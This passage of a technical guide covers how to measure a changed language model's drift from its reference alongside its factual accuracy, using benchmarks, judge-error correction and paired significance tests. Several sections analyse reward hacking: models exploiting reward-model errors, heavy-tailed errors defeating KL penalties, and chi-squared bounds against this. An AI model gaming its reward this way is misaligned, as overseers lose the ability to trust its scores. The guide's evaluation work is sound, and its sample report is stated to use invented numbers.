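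The trained model drifted from the original and became more accurate. The 10-point reduction did not come from saying less, since the trained model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 for the original. The two models also had similar scores on standard benchmarks.

Prasad and colleagues also measured where the drift occurred. Gemini had marked each claim as supported or unsupported, so they averaged the per-token KL separately for each kind. The table gives means and standard deviations across answers.

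| Text written by | Direction of KL | Supported claims | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | Forward | 0.0127 ± 0.007 | 0.0166 ± 0.008 |
| Trained model | Reverse | 0.0151 ± 0.008 | 0.0187 ± 0.012 |

KL was higher on unsupported claims than on supported ones, by 31 percent in the original model's text and 24 percent in the trained model's. (The paper's main text gives the difference as 10 to 20 percent.) The researchers see this as a sign that training mainly changed the claims that needed changing. That is plausible for the original model's text, where KL is high when the trained model's predictions differ from a false claim. But KL was also higher on the trained model's own false claims, and drift did not prevent those errors. Another explanation is that both models' predictions are less certain on unsupported claims, and uncertain predictions shift more easily.

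The difference is too small to identify individual errors. In the trained model's text, it is 0.0036 nats, or about a third of a standard deviation. If the values were normally distributed, a randomly chosen average for unsupported claims would exceed one for supported claims only about 60 percent of the time. These are averages over whole answers, and the values for single claims would probably overlap even more.

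KLCF, a training method from Li and colleagues, produced a larger gain in the model's own answers. It is based on the idea that a model should state what its base version knows and nothing else. For each question, the researchers sampled eight answers from the base model, split them into claims and checked the claims against Wikipedia. They used the supported claims as a checklist and trained a second model on both supported and refuted claims to score how likely a claim is to be true. Reinforcement learning then rewarded answers that covered the checklist and avoided claims with low scores.

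The share of supported claims in biographies rose from 46.8 to 61.2 percent for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Both the share of supported claims and the coverage of facts improved on another test, based on Wikipedia subjects. Rewarding truthfulness alone, without the second reward, raised the share for biographies to 69.6 percent but cut coverage on the Wikipedia test from 0.66 to 0.37.

KLCF's "consistency" with the base model is different from low drift. Li and colleagues turned off the KL penalty for this run and did not report the trained model's KL. They trained the model toward the base model's knowledge after an outside check had removed the errors, much like the reference restricted to right answers in the earlier calculation. If we treat each claim as a separate answer, moving from 46.8 to 61.2 percent requires a drift of at least 0.04 nats per claim. Li and colleagues acknowledge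 that the base model's knowledge may be incomplete or wrong, and rely on the Wikipedia check to limit the damage. AutoRAG-LoRA, by contrast, trained its model to match a reference that was given retrieved documents, without removing that reference's errors.

As models drifted, they lost facts in the experiments of Ye and colleagues but made fewer false claims in the factuality training. The reference model's accuracy on the questions and the training signal both explain much of this difference. Training on facts the model did not know reduced accuracy, while rewards based on checked claims improved it. Reinforcement learning can also raise accuracy by changing only a small minority of tokens, so the size of the drift may not show how much a model has improved.

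### Overoptimization and the KL penalty

Developers also rely on the KL penalty to stop a model from exploiting errors in its reward. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the harm from such errors grows with drift. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller proxy models on its ratings. They then optimized language models against the proxies and watched the gold score. With d as the square root of the reverse KL from the initial model, the gain in the gold score followed two simple formulas:

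- For best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one that the proxy rates highest, gain = d(α − βd).
- For reinforcement learning, gain = d(α − β ln d).

The constants α and β depend on the method and the proxy. In both cases, the gold score rises, peaks and then falls, while the proxy score keeps improving. For best-of-n sampling, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that d, which is four times the KL. For reinforcement learning, the gain returns to zero at e² (about 7.4) times the KL at the peak.

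These curves show that drift can track the harm from a flawed reward within one setup. The KL at which the gold score peaks depends on the proxy's size and training data, so the curves don't give a safe KL for other setups. Reinforcement learning also drifted much further in KL than best-of-n sampling for a similar gain. In these experiments, a KL penalty didn't improve the gold score at a given KL and acted much like stopping the training early, though the researchers warned that this might depend on their settings. The gold model represented human preferences, so the study has no direct evidence about factual accuracy. If people prefer a confident wrong answer, the gold score can rise while accuracy falls.

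### When a KL penalty can't help

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the reward as the sum of true utility and an error. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimize for it. They find that whether a KL penalty can fail completely depends on how quickly the probability of an error declines as errors get larger.

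A distribution is heavy-tailed if P(X > x) declines more slowly than any exponential as x increases, meaning that P(X > x) × exp(tx) grows without limit for every positive t. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, some model can achieve an arbitrarily high reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference. If the heavy tail comes from the error in the reward, the model can do this with no more utility than the reference.

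The proof works by moving a little probability to answers with extreme rewards. In the table, a model raises the total probability of the reference's highest-scoring answers and scales down the rest in proportion. Under the heavy-tailed reward, a reference answer scores above x with probability 1/x³, and the average score is 1.5. Under the light-tailed reward, the probability is exp(−x), and the average is 1.

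| Probability under reference | Probability under model | Reverse KL (nats) | Average heavy-tailed reward | Average light-tailed reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 1% | 0.082 | 3.0 | 1.14 |
| 10⁻¹² | 0.1% | 0.020 | 16.5 | 1.03 |
| 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.01% | 0.003 | 151 | 1.004 |

As the KL shrinks, the heavy-tailed reward grows very large, while the light-tailed reward returns to the reference model's average. The theorem proves that such models exist, but not that training will find them. In the last row, training would have to find answers that the reference model gives once in 10¹⁸ attempts.

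If errors in the reward are light-tailed and independent of utility, the best model under the KL penalty reaches arbitrarily high utility as the penalty weakens. Kwa and colleagues searched for extreme scores in existing reward models and found tails consistent with the light-tailed case. They warn that future rewards may differ, since heavy tails are common in other real-world data.

The theorem is less worrying for factual accuracy, because accuracy must lie between 0 and 100 percent. A small sequence drift therefore limits how far it can move. For the last model in the table, average reward rose a hundredfold, but 99.99 percent of the output is distributed as in the reference model and accuracy is practically unchanged. So a rising reward at low KL is not evidence that a model has become more accurate. A low KL gives some assurance that accuracy hasn't collapsed, but only if it is low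 for the whole answer.

### The chi-squared bound

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) propose a different penalty in *Correlated Proxies*. The chi-squared divergence of a model P from a reference Q is

χ²(P‖Q) = Σ (P(y) − Q(y))² / Q(y).

It increases much more than KL when a model raises the probability of something very rare. In the table above, it rises from 100 in the first row to 10¹⁰ in the last, while KL falls.

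Their bound requires the reward to have a positive correlation, r, with the true objective over the reference's answers. Measure both in standard deviations over those answers. Then

true gain ≥ ( reward gain − √( (1 − r²) × χ² ) ) / r.

The reward equals r times the true objective plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with it and has a standard deviation of √(1 − r²). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving from the reference to the model can change any quantity's average by at most its standard deviation times √χ². The remainder can therefore add at most √(1 − r²) · √χ² to the average reward, and any gain beyond that must come from the true objective. This argument doesn't work for KL in general, because a small KL doesn't limit the average of a heavy-tailed remainder. The chi-squared bound itself requires finite standard deviations, which rules out the heaviest tails.

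The theorem applies to any true objective, including factual accuracy. Suppose a reference model is right 60 percent of the time and a fact-checking reward has a correlation of 0.5 with correctness. Suppose also that training produces a χ² of 0.1, which for small changes corresponds to about 0.05 nats of KL. If the reward rises by 0.3 standard deviations, accuracy must rise by at least 2.6 percentage points. If the reward rises by 0.2 standard deviations, accuracy could fall by as much as 7.2 points. With a correlation of 0.9, the same 0.2 gain guarantees an improvement of at least 3.4 points.

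Unlike the bounds based on drift alone, this bound can show that accuracy has gone up, because it also uses the reward and its correlation with truth. When both scores have fixed limits, as with a fact-checker that grades from 0 to 1, KL can support a similar bound through Pinsker's inequality. Chi-squared has an advantage when the reward has no upper limit.

Both guarantees weaken as answers get longer, and the chi-squared guarantee weakens faster. KL adds up across tokens, but 1 + χ² multiplies if the tokens are independent. A drift of 0.02 nats per token corresponds to a χ² of about 0.04, which grows to roughly 130,000 over 300 tokens, so the bound no longer limits accuracy at all. Chi-squared may still be the better penalty in practice. Laidlaw and colleagues report that it reduced reward hacking more than KL did in four realistic settings, including training a language model on human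 preferences. But to use the bound as evidence of accuracy, a developer has to estimate the correlation r by fact-checking a sample of the reference model's answers.

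## Measuring accuracy alongside drift

To find out whether a changed model is still accurate, someone has to grade its answers and the reference model's answers to the same prompts. As when measuring drift, both models should run in the same software with the same settings. The procedure below has six steps and uses drift only in the last one.

### Step 1: Ask short questions with known answers

The easiest test of accuracy is a set of questions that each have one correct answer. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, which has 4,326 such questions. A language model grades each response against an answer key. A response is right if it contains the correct answer and nothing that contradicts it, and wrong if it contradicts the key, even with a hedge. Any other response counts as declining to answer. *Cortex* (2026),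 a study of storing documents in a model's weights, still uses these grades.

The three counts should stay separate, because a model can change how often it declines to answer without changing which questions it could answer correctly. The table uses invented results on 1,000 questions.

| | Reference | Changed model |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 400 | 380 |
| Wrong | 500 | 320 |
| Declined | 100 | 300 |
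| Accuracy on all questions | 40% | 38% |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | 44% | 54% |
| Right minus wrong, per 100 questions | −10 | +6 |

The changed model gave 20 fewer right answers and 180 fewer wrong ones. Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Wei and colleagues suggest giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining and −p for a wrong answer. If a model has a probability q of being right, its average score for answering is q − p(1 − q), so it should answer only when q is above p/(1 + p). That threshold is 50 percent for p = 1 and 90 percent for p = 9.

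SimpleQA's usual summary is an F-score, the harmonic mean of accuracy on all questions and accuracy on attempted ones. It equals 2 × right / (all questions + attempted questions), so an extra guess raises it on average if the chance of being right is more than half the current F-score. At an F-score of 42 percent, a guess with a 25 percent chance of being right still helps. A fixed penalty for wrong answers, chosen before the test, avoids rewarding such guesses.

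AA-Omniscience, a set of 6,000 questions on 42 professional and academic topics, uses p = 1 and tells models that declining is better than a wrong answer. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, point out a weakness in this score. A model that declined every question would get zero, which would have ranked it fourth among the 36 models they tested. They also report a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly. This rate is easy to misread, because a model that answers 99 of 100 questions correctly and gets the last one wrong has a hallucination rate of 100 percent. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) uses the same benchmark to study how well models predict their own performance.

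These benchmarks have known faults. Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3 percent of SimpleQA's questions have a problem, such as ambiguity or conflicting sources. When the answer key is wrong, a model loses a point for answering correctly. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) also found many near-duplicates, including 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. Their version keeps 1,000 questions, with corrected answers and an acceptable range for each numerical answer.

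Both versions deliberately favor questions that strong models got wrong, which makes them less useful for detecting lost knowledge. GPT-4o-mini answered only 8.6 percent of SimpleQA correctly, so a compressed copy of it could lose at most about 370 correct answers across the 4,326 questions. The test set should include plenty of questions that the reference gets right, ideally from the model's intended use. It should not include questions chosen because the reference failed them, since the changed model can't do worse on those.

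### Step 2: Check long answers claim by claim

The standard way to grade a long answer comes from Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*:

1. Ask the model for biographies of people who have Wikipedia pages, and set aside the prompts it declines.
2. Split each biography into "atomic facts", short sentences that each contain one piece of information.
3. Remove irrelevant claims, then mark each remaining claim as supported by Wikipedia or not.
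4. Divide the supported claims by all the claims in each biography, and average the results.

Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues built an automatic checker that retrieves Wikipedia passages for each claim and asks a language model whether the claim is true. *OpenFActScore* (2025) is an open-source version.

FActScore measures the share of a model's claims that one source supports, which only approximates the share that are true. Min and colleagues examined 30 claims that their human checkers had marked as unsupported and found that three were the checkers' mistakes, five were matters of opinion, and one came from a contradiction within Wikipedia. A claim that is missing from the source isn't necessarily false, so Li and colleagues, whose factuality training rewarded knowledge the base model already had, used separate labels for refuted claims and claims with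 too little evidence.

The score also doesn't measure what an answer leaves out. Alpaca and Vicuna, two early open models with seven billion parameters each, both scored about 40 percent, but Vicuna made 46 claims per biography and Alpaca made 17. Claims near the end of a biography were less accurate, so a model can raise its score by stopping sooner. Min and colleagues recommend reporting the share of prompts a model declines and the number of claims per answer alongside the score.

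A later method, SAFE, sets a target number of claims, K, and combines precision with recall:

precision = supported / all claims, recall = supported / K (at most 1)

F1@K is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of an answer's claims that are supported, and recall, the number of supported claims divided by K and capped at 1. With K = 40, an answer with 10 claims, all supported, has perfect precision but an F1@K of only 40 percent. An answer with 36 supported claims out of 45 gets about 85 percent. K reflects a judgment about how much a good answer should say, so both models should be scored with the same K.

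Other successors change how the text is split. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments." Shortening this to "France has a population of 64.5 million" removes the date and scope that a checker needs. But if the sentence stays whole, a wrong year makes all of it count as false. *TriQua* scores the main statement and each qualifier separately, so a wrong year makes only one of the three units false. On 157 biographies, its scores correlated with human scores at about 0.9, but a typical biography's score was off by about 8 percentage points. Two older splitting methods did almost as well.

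Splitting an answer into claims can also introduce errors. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *ElementCheck*, describe claims that are split too finely or change meaning when split, and their method checks simple sentences without splitting them. The problem may be small with a good splitter. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports a manual check of 410 extracted claims, which found one that misstated the original answer and 13 that made no sense without their context.

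FActScore's biographies were still in use in 2026, along with sets on wider subjects such as LongFact, LongWiki, Factory and FastFact-Bench. Scores depend heavily on the choice of topics. In the original FActScore study, ChatGPT scored 80 percent on the best-known people and 16 percent on the most obscure, so both models must write about the same people, including some obscure ones.

### Step 3: Separate faithfulness from accuracy

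When the prompt includes documents, each claim needs two checks: whether the documents support it, and whether it is true. Suppose 100 claims divide like this:

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Supported by the documents | 80 | 8 |
| Not supported | 7 | 5 |

Faithfulness is 88 percent and factual accuracy is 87 percent, but 15 claims pass one check and fail the other. Eight false claims are supported by the documents, so better documents would fix them. The model introduced the other five false claims without support from the documents.

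Faithfulness to a document and recall from memory can also move in opposite directions. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, tested models on a separate benchmark for each. Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4 percent on recall, up from 63.2 for its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, but 69.0 percent on faithfulness, down from 74.2. The faithfulness test also fails answers that are safe but too vague to help, such as "the company faced challenges" as an explanation for a fall in revenue.

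Citations cannot replace either check. Min and colleagues found that PerplexityAI, which searches the web before answering, cited sources for 36.0 percent of its supported sentences and 37.6 percent of its unsupported ones.

A practical test is to give both the reference model and the changed model the same questions under three conditions: with no documents, with correct documents, and with documents that contain a planted error. If the changed model is less accurate than the reference model only when it has no documents, it has probably lost knowledge that good retrieval can supply. The planted errors show how often each model repeats false information from a document.

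### Step 4: Measure the judge's errors

The language model that grades the answers, usually called the judge, also makes mistakes, though few on short answers. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded SimpleQA answers and disagreed with two of the grades. Haas and colleagues looked for harder cases by having the judge grade the same answers ten times. Its grades varied most on approximate numbers (180 stars an hour where the answer key had 200), answers with extra details, and partial refusals.

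Judges are much less reliable on long answers. Cheng and colleagues compared several with human ratings of 320 answers. From their published rates, one can work out that people found 252 of the answers fully faithful to the document and 68 not. The benchmark uses these two judges:

| Judge | Faithful answers passed | Unfaithful answers rejected | Overall agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 210 of 252 | 33 of 68 | 76% |
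| GPT-5 | 183 of 252 | 46 of 68 | 72% |

A judge that passed every answer would be useless, yet it would agree with people 79 percent of the time, more than either of these. Evaluating a judge therefore requires both its sensitivity (the share of right answers it passes) and its specificity (the share of wrong answers it rejects).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses these figures to correct a score. If the true accuracy is a, the judge passes a × sensitivity of the answers correctly and (1 − a) × (1 − specificity) by mistake. Solving for a gives

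a = (share passed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

If a judge with 95 percent sensitivity and 80 percent specificity passes 74 percent of answers, the implied true accuracy is 72 percent.

The correction can go wrong if the judge's error rates differ between the two models. Suppose the changed model's true accuracy is 69 percent, against the reference's 72, but it writes more confidently and the judge rejects only 70 percent of its wrong answers. The judge then passes 74.9 percent of its answers and 74.0 percent of the reference's, so the worse model appears slightly better. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that using one set of error rates for different models needs a justification, and that in close comparisons even a modest remaining bias can make the worse model appear better.

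People should therefore grade a random sample of answers from each model, without knowing which model wrote them. The sample must contain enough wrong answers, because with only 60, a specificity of 90 percent is uncertain by almost 8 points either way. The judge also shouldn't be the model that guided the training. In the hallucination training by Prasad and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro did both, so the training may have partly fitted Gemini's mistakes.

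Human graders also make mistakes. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check claims in AI-written research reports in their own fields, and hid claims with known answers among them. The specialists got 60.8 percent of the hidden claims right. Four in five of those claims contained a planted error, so at least about half of the specialists' wrong answers came from missing one. Accuracy rose to 90.9 percent over four rounds in which they reviewed verdicts and evidence from AI checkers rather than starting from scratch. Including a few claims with known answers is an easy way to test human graders on any difficult subject.

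### Step 5: Compare the models question by question

The paired comparison uses only the flips, split into leapfrogs (only the changed model is right) and drops (only the reference is right). If the change had no overall effect on accuracy, each flip would be equally likely to be either, like a coin toss. McNemar's test measures how far the split is from even:

z = (leapfrogs − drops) / √(leapfrogs + drops)

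A z beyond about ±1.96 would arise by chance less than 5 percent of the time. The table compares two changed models, each tested on 1,000 questions.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Leapfrogs | 45 | 56 |
| Drops | 75 | 64 |
| Change in accuracy (points) | −3.0 | −0.8 |
| z | −2.7 | −0.7 |
| Exact two-sided p-value | about 0.008 | about 0.52 |
| 95% interval for the change (points) | −5.1 to −0.9 | −2.9 to +1.3 |

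Both models flipped 120 answers, but only model A shows clear evidence of a loss.

Model B may still have lost accuracy, since its interval includes a loss of almost 3 points. Developers should decide in advance how large a loss they can accept, then use enough questions to detect it. An 80 percent chance of detecting a loss at the usual 5 percent significance level requires roughly 7.8 × flip rate / loss² questions. If 12 percent of questions flip, detecting a 3-point loss takes about 1,050 questions, and detecting a 1-point loss takes about 9,400.

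Exact coin-toss probabilities are better when there are few flips. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example with 20 problems, in which a new method fixes eight failures and breaks one success. The test excludes the 11 problems on which the methods agree. A split at least as uneven as eight to one has a probability of 20/512, or 0.039.

Both models answer the same questions, so a test that treats their scores as independent wastes information. If model A scored 59 percent and its reference 62, such a test would give a z of only −1.4 and miss the loss. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) makes this argument for compressed models and recommends an exact one-sided test, which tests only for losses. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard and found that the unpaired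 test needed a median of 2.15 times as many questions as the paired test.

A few details can spoil the comparison:

- Random sampling and judge errors cause flips of their own. Running the reference twice shows how many to expect without any change to the model.
- If people recheck the flips, they must recheck leapfrogs and drops alike, plus a sample of questions without a flip. Rechecking only the drops would make the changed model look better than it is.
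- Declined answers need a second test. One test compares right answers with everything else, and another compares wrong answers with everything else.
- Anyone who tests 20 harmless copies at the 5 percent level should expect about one false alarm.

Long answers need a different calculation, which should use the prompt as its unit, because the two models' answers contain different claims and the claims within one answer tend to be right or wrong together. One subtracts the reference model's score from the changed model's score on each prompt, averages the differences, and resamples whole prompts to get a confidence interval.

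### Step 6: Read drift and accuracy together

The drift and accuracy results have four possible combinations. Drift is "low" if it is close to the noise floor or to the drift of a copy already known to be good. Accuracy has "held" if the interval rules out any loss the developer would mind.

| Drift | Accuracy | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Held | The model behaves much like its reference, including its mistakes | Test obscure topics and long documents, where damage may show first |
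| Low | Fallen | A few decisive tokens changed, the drift came from unsuitable text, or the test setup differs | Rerun the reference in the same setup, then measure drift on the answers that dropped |
| High | Held | The style changed, gains and losses canceled out, or the test is too crude | Count flips and declined answers, and look for a constant answer such as "yes" |
| High | Fallen | Heavy compression, harmful training or a software fault | Read some outputs, check the files and settings, then try a milder version |

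The checks that apply when accuracy has held also apply when it has risen, including the check for a constant answer. If drift is low but accuracy has clearly fallen, the setup is especially suspect. The loss can be real, but a wrong answer format or a changed judge is often a simpler explanation.

Drift is still useful for detecting badly damaged copies. Nikolić and colleagues describe a way to check for drift on realistic prompts that takes few computing resources. The original model writes the answers, the copy reads the same text, and the software compares the two models' predictions only at the answer's tokens. Storing only the original's 60 most likely tokens at each position lets a million positions fit in less than half a gigabyte.

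Drift can also help choose which answers people should read. Sorting prompts by drift shows where the model changed most, and a reviewer can check whether each change concerns a fact or only its wording. Errors the model shares with the reference model will be among the low-drift answers, so the reviewer should read a random sample of those too. Accuracy on the high-drift prompts alone isn't an estimate of overall accuracy.

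Drift gives the clearest evidence when a copy is supposed to be identical to the original. If someone moves a model to a new server without changing its weights, any drift above the noise floor points to a fault that an accuracy test might miss. Drift within the noise floor shows that the copy matches the original on the tested text, so the original's accuracy results remain the best guide to the copy's accuracy.

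### A sample report

All the numbers below are invented. The model is a 4-bit copy of an eight-billion-parameter assistant, and the reference is the 16-bit original.

| Test | Original | Copy | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 short questions: right | 62.0% | 59.0% | −3.0 (−5.1 to −0.9) |
| 1,000 short questions: wrong | 29.0% | 33.5% | +4.5 (+2.3 to +6.7) |
| 1,000 short questions: declined | 9.0% | 7.5% | −1.5 (−2.7 to −0.3) |
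| 200 biographies: supported claims | 78.4% | 76.9% | −1.5 (−3.4 to +0.4) |
| 300 questions with documents: faithful claims | 91.2% | 90.8% | −0.4 (−1.9 to +1.1) |
| 300 questions with documents: true claims | 89.5% | 89.0% | −0.5 (−2.1 to +1.1) |

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Decide whether the copy can replace the original in a help-desk assistant; largest acceptable loss, set in advance: 2.5 points |
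| Paired test on short questions | 45 leapfrogs, 75 drops, z = −2.7, exact p = 0.008 |
| Flips between two runs of the original | 14 in 1,000 |
| Length of biographies | 31 claims on average for the original, 30 for the copy; neither declined any |
| Judge | Passed 98% of right answers from both models; rejected 95% of the original's wrong answers and 94% of the copy's |
| Human check | 300 short answers per model, graded blind, plus all flips; the results include the corrections |
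| Drift | KL(copy‖original) on the copy's short answers, exact over the full vocabulary: mean 0.021 nats per token, median 0.001, 99th percentile 0.31 |
| Drift per answer | 0.25 nats, at an average of 12 tokens |
| Noise floor | 0.0003 nats per token, same software and hardware |
| Reading | High drift, accuracy fallen on questions from memory; no loss found with documents, and the intervals rule out one above 2.5 points |
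| Decision | Use the copy only when retrieval supplies documents; test a 5-bit copy for questions from memory |
| Not tested | Languages other than English, documents with false claims, conversations longer than one turn |
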